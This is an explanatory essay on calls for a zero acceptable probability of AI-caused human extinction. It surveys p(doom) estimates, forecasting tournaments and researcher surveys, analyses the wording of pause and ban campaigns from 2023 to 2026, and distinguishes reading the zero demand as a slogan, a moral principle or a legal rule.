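# Calls for zero acceptable probability of AI-caused human extinction

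## What does it mean to call a chance of extinction acceptable?

Some campaigners, researchers and politicians hold that even the smallest chance of artificial intelligence (AI) causing human extinction is unacceptable. *What's the risk of AI causing human extinction?*, an online collection of expert opinions, quotes the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who wrote in the *Journal of Democracy* in September 2023 that "the tiniest probability of a major catastrophe", including extinction, "is still unacceptable". Many AI scientists backed a weaker claim in May 2023, when they signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) recounts. A person can agree with that statement and still accept some risk of extinction,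 as people accept some risk of pandemics.

To call a chance of extinction acceptable is to judge that its estimated probability falls within the limit one will tolerate. Evidence can raise or lower the estimate, but no experiment can settle the limit, because it depends on what people value and what they would gain by taking the risk. Two people can therefore both want AI development to stop even if one thinks extinction is more likely than not and the other puts it at one in ten thousand but considers even that too high.

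### Extinction, doom and the limits people set

Extinction risk is the probability that every human dies. Existential risk also includes the probability that people survive but permanently lose control of their own affairs, or that civilisation collapses and never recovers, so it is always at least as high as extinction risk.

Writers on AI often use "extinction" and "existential catastrophe" interchangeably. In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, with AI accounting for about ten percentage points of that. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives one in six as Ord's probability of human extinction, though Ord was counting any permanent destruction of humanity's potential. A catastrophe that spares the species could also lead to extinction later. Mandel (2023) points out in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential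 Risk, and Human Risk Perception* that such a catastrophe could set technology back for so long that humanity is unprepared for some later threat.

The informal name for a person's estimate is p(doom), short for "probability of doom". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes it as a subjective probability that AI brings about extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and adds that there is no standard method for calculating it. You cannot check such an estimate unless you know what time span it covers and which outcomes count. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, warns in its *List of p(doom) values* that people use different definitions and often leave out the time span. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, gave an estimate of 10% to 25%, but *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as referring to something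 going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation, which need not mean extinction.

An example makes the terms for the limit easier to follow. A warden decides whether people may skate on a frozen lake.

A risk threshold is the highest probability of a harm that a person or rule will accept from an activity. A warden might, for example, open a frozen lake whenever the chance of someone falling through that day is below one in a million. *The Economics of p(doom)* applies this idea to AI, examining how large an extinction risk a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for faster economic growth.

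Zero tolerance means that the highest acceptable probability is exactly zero. A warden who applied this standard would never open a frozen lake, because ice of any thickness has some chance of breaking.

A de minimis risk is one so small that a person or rule treats it as zero. For example, skaters who say they accept no risk of death still go out on the ice, ignoring the tiny chance that a meteorite will kill them. Strictly speaking, they do accept some risk.

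Residual risk is the risk that remains after all precautions. After a warden has drilled test holes in a frozen lake, roped off the thin ice near the inlet and posted someone with a ladder, a skater may still fall through.

Background risk is the risk people face whether or not they take up a particular activity. For humanity, it is the chance of extinction from nature and from human activity other than AI. The natural part seems to be small. Laplace's law of succession is a rough rule which says that an event that hasn't happened in *n* periods has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next. A hundred centuries of human survival gives about a 1% chance of extinction in the next century, which is the upper limit given in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). Using the roughly three thousand centuries *Homo sapiens* has existed gives about 0.03%. *ARCHES*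 concludes that if humanity goes extinct within a century, human activity will almost certainly be the cause.

### What a probability covers

"A 5% chance of extinction" is incomplete unless it specifies the period or activity it covers. If it covers a century and the danger is spread evenly, the yearly chance is about 0.05%, or one in two thousand. If it covers a single year and every later year is as dangerous, humanity has less than a 1% chance of surviving the century. If it applies to each new AI model, the yearly chance depends on how many models companies build. A rule that allows "no more than 1%" also has no definite meaning until someone specifies the period or activity.

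Estimates of the chance of extinction from AI depend on the period they cover and the assumptions behind them. The largest forecasting exercise on the subject was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its participants included "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about near-term events. According to an account that Rose Hadshar wrote with the Institute, their median estimate was 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters who replied raised their estimate for 2100 from about 0.2% to 1% when told to suppose that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070.

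People who disagree about the risk from AI this century can agree more closely about the risk over a longer period. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute had people worried about AI debate sceptics. It reports that the two groups were roughly 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, which the sceptics put at about 0.1%. Their estimates for the next thousand years were closer, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. Some of that agreement comes from a looser definition, because the thousand-year question also included large falls in population and very low well-being. Still, the sceptics saw a substantial long-term risk from AI.

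It also matters whether a figure covers all causes or AI alone. The tournament produced both kinds, and they are easy to confuse. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Institute's research director, gave the chance of extinction by 2100 from any source as 6% according to experts and 1% according to superforecasters. Later in the interview, speaking from memory, Karger gave those same numbers as the risk from AI. The AI figures are 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters.

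A decision about AI depends on the difference in risk between going ahead and holding back, which is not quite the same as AI's share of the total risk. The nearest thing to a measurement of that difference concerns a lesser disaster than extinction, a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of a survey of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute conducted in May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly up to 2030. With rapid progress, the figure for all causes was 15%. A person could therefore correctly cite the same survey to describe the danger as 15%, as 10%, or as the eight percentage points that rapid progress adds to slow progress.

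### What researchers and forecasters have estimated

The tournament brought together 89 superforecasters, 32 AI experts and 48 experts on other threats. They wrote out their reasons, argued in teams and could win rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. The tournament counted any fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Mandel notes that both groups rated AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction.

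*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion between experts and superforecasters barely changed anyone's views. Later evidence hasn't shown which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did equally well overall on the 38 near-term questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Accuracy on three-year questions may also be a poor guide to accuracy about 2100.

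The other much-quoted source is an October 2023 survey of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The survey team contacted everyone they could reach who had recently published at six leading venues, and 2,778 people, or 15%, replied. Each respondent received one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

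| Cause in the question | Time span | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None given | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future AI | None given | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances | Next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are about two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high answers. The median in the table's second row is twice that in the first, even though losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause the disaster and so cannot be the likelier outcome. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was inconsistent, but the pattern suggests that the estimates are rough. Grace and colleagues warn that wording can change answers a great deal. They cite an experiment in which college graduates gave risk estimates almost a million times lower after seeing examples of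 rare events, such as death by lightning.

By the definitions above, this was a survey of existential risk. Katja Grace, who led it, concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that nobody can tell how much of the 5% stands for literal extinction, and that the share may be low. Critics have gone further, as in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Worried researchers may also have been more likely to reply. Grace's best answer to this concern is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. That makes it unlikely that a committed minority produced the result, but the estimates of people who have barely considered the question carry little authority.

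People often quote figures like these without the questions that produced them. In *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, PauseAI writes that AI researchers on average see a 14% chance of "very bad outcomes" once someone builds superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The page gives neither the date of the estimate nor a period for the outcome. The number looks like the 14.4% in the table, but PauseAI's wording matches a different question, from the 2022 edition of the survey, about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The mean answer to that question fell to 9% in 2023.

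The tournament and the survey are both old now. The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the researchers answered the survey in 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but in November 2026 *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used the 2023 answers as the benchmark for expert opinion.

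Newer estimates exist, but none directly replaces the older ones. In March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from all causes at 5%, and *The Economics of p(doom)* attributes about three percentage points of that to AI. The 2026 expert panel estimated only the chance of the catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Its 2% and 10% are no higher than the 12% that experts in the 2022 tournament gave for an AI catastrophe, a figure that PauseAI lists, but the panels differed and the later one gave estimates for particular speeds of progress. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at a Harvard event averaged about 50% on nearly the same question that the AI researchers had answered, but its members had chosen to attend a talk on the subject. Kauk put the researchers' question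 to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, which probably reflects what people have written, including published surveys.

These estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred, and almost none of them is zero. Yann LeCun, perhaps the best-known sceptic among AI pioneers, rates the danger as less likely than an asteroid strike, which is a de minimis risk but not zero. Some individuals do answer zero. Kauk found that the middle 90% of the researchers' replies in 2023 ran from 0% to 70%, so roughly one in twenty or more must have entered zero or very close to it. Grace suspects that many of those entries stand for tiny fractions of a percent. But no group in any of these surveys has a median or mean of zero. Whether the superforecasters' 0.38% or the experts' 3% is closer to the truth matters a great deal to someone whose threshold is 1% over the century, but not to someone whose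 threshold is zero, since both figures exceed it.

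## What have pause and stop campaigns said about the risk?

The best-known campaigns against advanced AI have demanded measures ranging from a six-month pause to a permanent ban, but hardly any of their texts include a risk threshold, and few use the word "unacceptable". Their standards are clearer from the conditions they set for letting development continue. A campaign isn't demanding zero risk if developers could meet its condition while some chance of extinction remained.

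### The two appeals of 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, was the first large appeal. The Institute asked every AI laboratory to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. More than 31,000 people signed the letter, which asked whether to build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" but did not use the word "extinction".

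The signatories wanted powerful systems delayed until people could be confident that "their risks will be manageable". This wording accepts some risk, since a managed risk still exists. They added that the confidence should increase with a system's potential effects, so the standard would be strictest for a system that could kill everyone. They also wanted safety protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That phrase comes from criminal trials, where jurors may convict despite far-fetched doubts about the defendant's guilt. A footnote links it to the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, under which systems must not pose an "unreasonable safety risk".

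Reasonable doubt is about the strength of the evidence, while unreasonable risk is about the size of the danger. The letter leaves open whether it would be good enough for a developer to show beyond a reasonable doubt that a new model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster. The organisers did want the halt to be limited. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), published nine days later, explained that they did not want to ban AI research as a whole or products already on the market.

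The risk of extinction gained prominence on 30 May 2023 with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for making its reduction a global priority. The statement's key word is "mitigating", which means making something less severe. The organisers wanted words that many people could sign. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) notes that the preamble, which explained how hard experts found it to voice such concerns, was more than twice as long as the statement.

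Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, praised the world's cooperation on nuclear risks in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* and called for the same level of effort on AI. That cooperation has left thousands of warheads in place, so matching it would not bring the risk from AI to zero. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic could sign the statement and keep building more powerful systems without contradicting it.

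### PauseAI's plane, revolver and shark

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023. That year, he argued for a pause in an article with Otto Barten, who directs the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that informs the public about such risks. The two wrote that continuing development meant "literally betting our lives" on AI laboratories solving the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI act on human values. They wanted governments to stop AI at a "safe level", meaning models no more capable than GPT-4.

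Their pause would let development continue once regulators "are convinced" that a particular model would not risk a takeover or an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster than anyone can follow. Going further would require the alignment problem to be "decisively solved" first. The test for continuing depends on regulators' judgment, which could be wrong, although a model that "will not risk" a takeover would, read literally, have zero chance of causing one. PauseAI uses stronger language on its page about extinction and demands a guarantee, saying it wants superhuman AI "to be provably safe" and under democratic control.

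On the same page, readers are asked whether they would board a test flight of a new plane if engineers saw a 14% chance of a crash. Almost everyone would refuse, which shows that their threshold for a flight is below 14%, but it could be 5% or one in ten million. People board ordinary airliners knowing that a few crash, so the comparison appeals to a nonzero limit that most readers already have.

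PauseAI has placed several such comparisons among the scientists' and executives' estimates in its list of p(doom) values: Russian roulette, a gunshot wound to the chest, a year of weekly BASE jumping and the yearly risk of a shark attack. The shark attack is at the bottom, next to the estimate of the sceptic Yann LeCun. In Russian roulette, one pull of the trigger with a single bullet in six chambers gives a one-in-six chance of death, or about 17%. The list also includes ten pulls. If the player spins the cylinder each time, the chance of dying is 1 − (5/6)^10, or about 84%.

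Such a scale is no use to someone who tolerates no risk, since every entry on it is too high. It works on readers who swim in the sea but would never play Russian roulette, by showing them how many experts put the risk from AI closer to that of Russian roulette than to that of a shark attack. PauseAI also quotes Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, as saying that he has never met anyone in an AI laboratory who put the risk of the next model "blowing up the planet" below 1%. His remark works in a similar way, because it shocks people who think 1% is far too much.

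Below the list, though, PauseAI tells readers that "however high your p(doom) is", they probably agree that AI companies should not "gamble with our future". Read literally, this includes a reader whose estimate is one in a million, and it is the closest the group comes to zero tolerance. But the word "gamble" leaves unclear whether the objection is that the odds are bad or that the public hasn't consented. Good enough odds would answer the first objection but not the second, which consent would answer even if some risk remained.

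### From a pause to a ban

Stop AI, a civil-resistance group whose members barricade the entrances of AI companies, has gone further since 2024. It wants governments to "permanently ban the development of smarter-than-human AI" and to destroy every existing general-purpose model at least as capable as GPT-4. Its members see no point in building smarter-than-human AI to cure cancer without proof that it will "stay safe forever". They say no experiment can prove this, "so we should never build it".

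This campaign comes closer than any other to demanding zero. Its members never write that the acceptable probability is zero, but their argument has the same effect for smarter-than-human AI, because no estimate, even one in a trillion, amounts to proof. They would also give up almost anything to prevent extinction. Their proposal would eventually phase out all but the smallest neural networks, and they write that "infrastructure collapse is better than human extinction". They would still permit small, specialised tools, but they think these would keep a safe distance from general-purpose AI only "at least for a little while", so they concede some risk in what they would allow.

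ControlAI campaigns against a narrower target, superintelligence. Its organisers want countries to stop anyone, anywhere, from creating it, and promise that a prohibition "can prevent this risk". This is more ambitious than mitigating the risk, which the signatories of the May 2023 statement called for. The organisers also tell visitors that top experts see an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". The signatories had listed AI extinction risk and nuclear war together as priorities, without comparing how likely they were. The public figures who support ControlAI ask for different things. Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary, writes that "control must come first", while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy wants "hard limits" on AI that improves itself.

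In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which has since gathered more than 134,000 signatures. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, according to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

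The first condition, scientific agreement on safety, leaves room for some residual risk, because scientists can agree that something is safe without believing that nothing could go wrong, as they do with vaccines that harm a very small number of people. The statement doesn't indicate how much risk would be acceptable. The second condition, public support, has little to do with the size of the risk. If the public didn't want superintelligence, the prohibition would stay in force even for a machine that every scientist thought harmless.

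Individual signatories demand different levels of safety. Bengio wants a guarantee, with scientists working out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". Jon Wolfsthal, who has served on the US National Security Council, would keep the technology contained until its developers "know" that it cannot escape human control. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls creating superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral", as well as unnecessary. They could all sign the same text because scientists are left to decide what "safely" means.

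### Coxon's resignation

The campaigns gained allies in 2026. In March, Bannon, progressives, trade unions and religious groups jointly issued a declaration of 34 principles (AFP, *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, 2026). In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development (Lichtenberg, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, 2026). The employees wanted to be able to slow down, a more modest aim than a ban.

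On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. Coxon had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage in making a language model. According to Fortune (2026), Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that both companies were racing to superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before any company shares would have vested.

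The posts spread further than any earlier warning of the kind. The technology blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views within five days. Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024 had drawn 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 about one million. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, since Americans had turned against data centres over the preceding months. He also warns that a claim's wide reach is not evidence that it is true. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein use the term "availability cascade" for what happens when a belief becomes more plausible to people because they keep hearing it, whether or not it is true.

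Coxon's complaint was about the companies' conduct. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that Coxon called their safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake. Inadequate work could in principle become adequate, so the criticism doesn't depend on the acceptable probability of extinction being zero.

Responses from inside Anthropic turned the resignation into a public argument about probabilities. Evan Hubinger, who leads its Alignment Science team, agreed with Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found such replies more shocking than the resignation. Amodei, Anthropic's head, wrote "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and then, as paddo recounts, published a plan to keep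 building. Amodei and Coxon disagreed more about what to do about AI than about how dangerous it is.

Journalists made the same kind of comparison as PauseAI. In *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. Axios adds that almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Regulators license all three knowing that each sometimes kills people, so the comparison supports a limit far below 10% but doesn't settle whether it should be zero. The public outcry doesn't settle this either, because people were reacting to an estimate of more than one in ten and might have reacted differently to one in ten million.

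Politicians responded within days, and few of them spoke of thresholds. Lichtenberg records that the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and that a former British Treasury minister wanted an international treaty on superintelligence. Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, used the most absolute wording. He urged countries that week to put "cast-iron guarantees" around the safety and security of AI, according to Fortune (2026), though he meant safety in general and not specifically protection against extinction.

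### Sanders in the Senate

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, had taken up the cause a month before Coxon resigned. In a letter of 10 August to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, Sanders (2026) told them to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". He reminded them that Meta had promised to stop development if a model reached a critical level of risk that it could not mitigate, and that OpenAI had promised to halt until it had strong safeguards. Sanders argued that AI had now reached that point. He was demanding that the companies respect thresholds they had set themselves, all of which were above zero.

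By September the demand had become stricter. Sanders (2026), in *Pause AI Development NOW*, called for an "immediate PAUSE on advanced AI development, and a permanent BAN on superintelligence". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the pause would end once a federal regulator had set safety rules, but the ban would not end. Developers could therefore resume work on advanced AI while some risk remained, but they could not build superintelligence, however strong the evidence that it was safe.

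On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, saw a political strategy built on human survival in the prepared text, which included warnings from Hinton, Bengio and several heads of AI companies. The declaration had no legal force because, as Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, only the president can formally declare a national emergency. Gioino adds that the bill has not moved since it went to a Senate committee in September. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats will control both chambers.

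Sanders's speech contains the line that sounds most like zero tolerance, "I would rather be safe than sorry." *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that he said this after granting that the experts' fears might be "misplaced" and that AI might turn out well. He was answering people who might call him an alarmist, and elsewhere in the speech he spoke of "a real possibility" that AI could threaten humanity's existence. In that context, the line is about how to act on a serious warning that may prove wrong, rather than a general rule against anything with any chance of ending in disaster. It gives no figure for how low the risk would have to be.

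Sanders's comparisons set an ordinary safety standard. He told the Senate that if a toy killed children, the authorities would investigate the manufacturer, and if a restaurant made its customers sick, the state would close it. Nobody requires toys that could never hurt a child, and a restaurant can usually reopen after it has cleaned its kitchen. These examples support his complaint that Congress lets companies develop AI without "the most basic safeguards", but they give less support to a permanent ban. They also leave out what is special about extinction, since the authorities in both cases act after someone has been harmed.

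### How rare is an explicit demand for zero?

The table sorts the main texts by what they ask for. The last column gives the answer that their wording supports.

| Source and date | Words about the risk | What they ask for | Could development go on with some risk left? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" | A six-month halt and lower risk | Yes |
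| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | "mitigating the risk of extinction" | Lower risk | Yes |
| PauseAI, from 2023 | "provably safe" | A halt until there is a guarantee | Unclear |
| Stop AI, from 2024 | "stay safe forever" | A permanent halt, because no guarantee is possible | No, for smarter-than-human AI |
| ControlAI | "can prevent this risk" | A halt to superintelligence | Yes, for lesser systems |
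| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | "broad scientific consensus" | A halt until scientists agree and the public consents | Yes |
| Coxon, September 2026 | "gambling with our lives" | Responsible conduct | Unclear |
| Sanders, December 2026 | "rather be safe than sorry" | A pause until there are rules, and a permanent halt to superintelligence | Yes, but never for superintelligence |

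None of these texts sets the acceptable probability of extinction at zero or any other number. The hypothesis that explicit demands for zero are rare therefore holds for the campaigns' main public texts, though placards, interviews and members' own posts may well be blunter. Bengio's sentence about "the tiniest probability", from an article under his own name, remains the plainest statement of zero tolerance, and the texts he signed with others are all weaker.

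Campaigners who don't state a threshold may still reject any risk. A joint statement attracts more signatures if it doesn't specify a limit, because a person who tolerates no risk and a person who would accept 1% can both sign it.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has signed all three of the joint texts in the table and openly wants a limit above zero. In a statement for ControlAI, Russell calls it "completely unacceptable" to proceed towards superintelligence "without any concrete plan to control it". Russell then asks for regulation that "reduces the risk to an acceptable level", which makes sense only if some level of risk is acceptable. Russell similarly described the Statement on Superintelligence as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a call for "adequate safety measures".

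For now, Russell and Stop AI would halt much of the same work, because Russell thinks developers don't understand their systems well enough to comply with any effective regulation. If developers came to understand a superintelligent system well enough to show that it had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction, Russell's standard might let them build it. Stop AI's members would still object to building it, because those odds don't prove that the system will stay safe forever.

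## Is the demand for zero a slogan, a moral principle or a rule?

People who say "no chance of extinction is acceptable" can mean three things. Some use the sentence as a slogan, to protest that AI companies are running far too high a risk now. Some are stating a moral principle, that nobody may impose a risk of extinction on other people, whatever its probability. And some want a rule under which nobody gets permission to build a system until they have proved that it carries no risk. These groups would disagree about whether to accept a smaller risk and what a law should require.

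### What each reading commits a speaker to

The demand for zero can be a slogan, like the "Zero accidents" signs of construction firms that still accept some risk when they send people up ladders. Someone who uses it this way would accept some risk of extinction, though they may never have worked out how much, and believes the present risk is higher than that. Their case therefore depends on estimates of the present risk. Axios cites several that exceed almost any limit someone might set, including Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% and Elon Musk's, which has been as high as 20%.

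A critic can refute the slogan by showing that the risk is much lower than the speaker thinks, or that a halt would barely reduce it. Matthew Barnett makes the second argument in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* (2024), a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. He would oppose a five-year delay that cut existential risk by 0.001 percentage points, because it would also postpone cures and economic growth. He might campaign for a delay that cut the risk by ten percentage points, but he finds such a large reduction implausible.

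Someone who holds the moral principle could accept all of Barnett's figures and still object to building the AI. They have to refuse a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction as firmly as a one-in-ten chance, even if the reward is a cure for cancer. The principle is about imposing a risk on others, so it doesn't settle what people may do if everyone consents. To refute it, a critic needs a case in which imposing a tiny chance of extinction is plainly right. Suppose an asteroid will almost certainly kill everyone, and the only rocket that can deflect it has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing another disaster that would also kill everyone. Anyone who would launch the rocket must give up the principle or add an exception to it.

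The rule is about procedure, and a person can support it without believing the moral principle. They might accept a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction but doubt that regulators can measure a risk that small, or that companies would report it honestly. A law that demands proof of safety would then be the safest practical choice. Its supporters have to accept that a harmless system stays illegal if nobody can prove it harmless. They would have reason to drop the rule if it drove the work to countries where no regulator would look. They would also have reason to drop it if it turned out that no developer could ever satisfy it, unless they wanted a permanent ban.

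People who confuse these demands talk past each other. A critic who answers the slogan by pointing out that nothing is free of risk has replied to the moral principle and left the complaint about a 10% risk unanswered. Lowering an estimate from 10% to 0.1% would not reassure someone who holds the principle. A legislator who turned the slogan into a statute would forbid systems that many of the protesters would have accepted.

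Campaigners can also gain from the confusion. Most people agree that a one-in-ten chance of extinction is too high. Campaigners who count that agreement as support for a law requiring proof of no risk overstate what people have agreed to.

### Questions that separate them

Asking a speaker a few questions will often reveal which of these they mean. The table gives the answers to expect.

| Question | Slogan | Moral principle | Rule |
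|---|---|---|---|
| Would you accept a one-in-a-million chance of extinction? | Perhaps | No | No, unless the law treats it as zero |
| Would you accept AI that lowered total extinction risk? | Probably | Only with an exception for such cases | Not if the AI adds any risk of its own |
| Do you apply the same standard to other technologies? | Yes, since the complaint is that AI gets special treatment | Yes, to any that could kill everyone | Not necessarily, since a law can cover AI alone |

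A speaker who would accept a one-in-a-million risk of extinction can't hold zero as a moral principle. A refusal is harder to interpret. The speaker may not believe that anyone could know the risk was so low, so the question should ask them to suppose that the figure is correct. They may also accept some risks but think this one too high for the benefit on offer, since a one-in-a-million chance of killing about eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Asking again about one in a trillion would distinguish that person from someone who refuses on principle.

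Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of going extinct this century without advanced AI. An AI system would add 0.2 percentage points but remove 0.5 by helping to prevent pandemics, so the total risk would fall to 0.7%. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival should want that system, but someone who thinks it wrong to expose others to a new danger may still refuse it.

Comparisons with other technologies can mislead, because aircraft and medicines can't kill everybody. A person can consistently tolerate some plane crashes but no chance of extinction. A fairer test is whether people who demand zero risk of extinction from AI are equally strict about other work that might end humanity, such as engineering new pathogens.

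### Joseph Miller's one in ten thousand

In spring 2024 Joseph Miller published a post on the Effective Altruism Forum called "Why I'm doing PauseAI". A reader asked in the comments how low the risk would have to be before AI development could resume. Miller replied that AI's benefits would justify an extinction risk of about one in ten thousand for each new model in OpenAI's GPT series of language models. Miller estimated roughly the same risk for GPT-5, which had not yet come out, and would have been content for a pause to begin after its release.

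Miller, who helps to organise PauseAI's events in Britain, would accept a risk a hundred times higher than one in a million, which on today's population amounts to 800,000 expected deaths per model. Miller therefore doesn't hold the moral principle that only zero risk is acceptable, or want a rule that requires proof of no risk. Yet in the same discussion Miller warned that governments were on course to allow "terrible gambles with the fate of humanity", a phrase that could be mistaken for absolutism if read alone.

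Miller also addressed total risk, saying he would accept a higher chance of extinction from AI if there were a concrete plan for using it to prevent pandemics and other man-made disasters, although he expected AI to worsen those dangers before it reduced them. He quoted Toby Ord's estimates, which put the risks from nuclear war and climate change at one in a thousand each, and said that if solving such problems took a few more GPTs, the risks would start to "even out". By those figures, ten new models with a risk of one in ten thousand each would add about as much risk as eliminating the danger of nuclear war would remove.

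Miller set this limit for each new GPT but didn't give a total or explain whether rival companies' models count, so it is unclear how many models the limit would allow. His figure also can't be taken as the position of PauseAI as a whole, because he expected the main organisers to agree that GPT-5 was very unlikely to end the world but wasn't sure whether they thought the risk acceptable.

### Greg Colbourn's one per cent

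In the thread that Eevee started, Greg Colbourn wrote on 27 November 2024 that even a 1% chance of "death by collateral damage" would be "totally unacceptable coming from any other industry". This is compatible with Miller's answer, even though it sounds stricter. A person can reject a one-in-a-hundred risk and still accept a risk of one in ten thousand.

Colbourn reached the 1% through a rough calculation, multiplying a supposed 10% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, arrives within five years by a 10% chance that it then causes extinction. He considered both numbers far too low and preferred 50% and 90%, which give 45%. He chose 1% to show that even a reader with modest estimates should support a pause, so the highest risk he would accept is no more than 1% and may be lower.

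Colbourn wanted AI to meet the standard that already applies to the pharmaceutical, nuclear and aviation industries. He found it absurd that people tolerate a risk of death from AI that they would never tolerate from them. Another forum user, Matrice Jacobine, objected that regulators of those industries work from statistics, whereas Colbourn was multiplying guesses. Jacobine added that climate change or a natural pandemic could plausibly carry a 1% risk of global catastrophe too, and that hardly any environmentalists want to halt all industry at once.

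Colbourn replied that climate change threatened catastrophe rather than extinction, and that its danger built up over time, whereas a single uncontrolled superintelligence would be enough to cause extinction. Jacobine's point about guesswork is a good reason to distrust the 1% figure, but it doesn't show that a 1% chance would be acceptable if the figure were right.

In an earlier post, *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high*, Colbourn (2023) called for an indefinite global stop until nearly all experts agreed that AI was safe from an extinction standpoint or the world voted to continue. He guessed that such a vote might come even if experts put the risk at 1% or 10%, because people might need AGI to solve other problems or might want to gamble on a utopia. He called it "outrageous" to force that gamble on the whole world without a democratic mandate.

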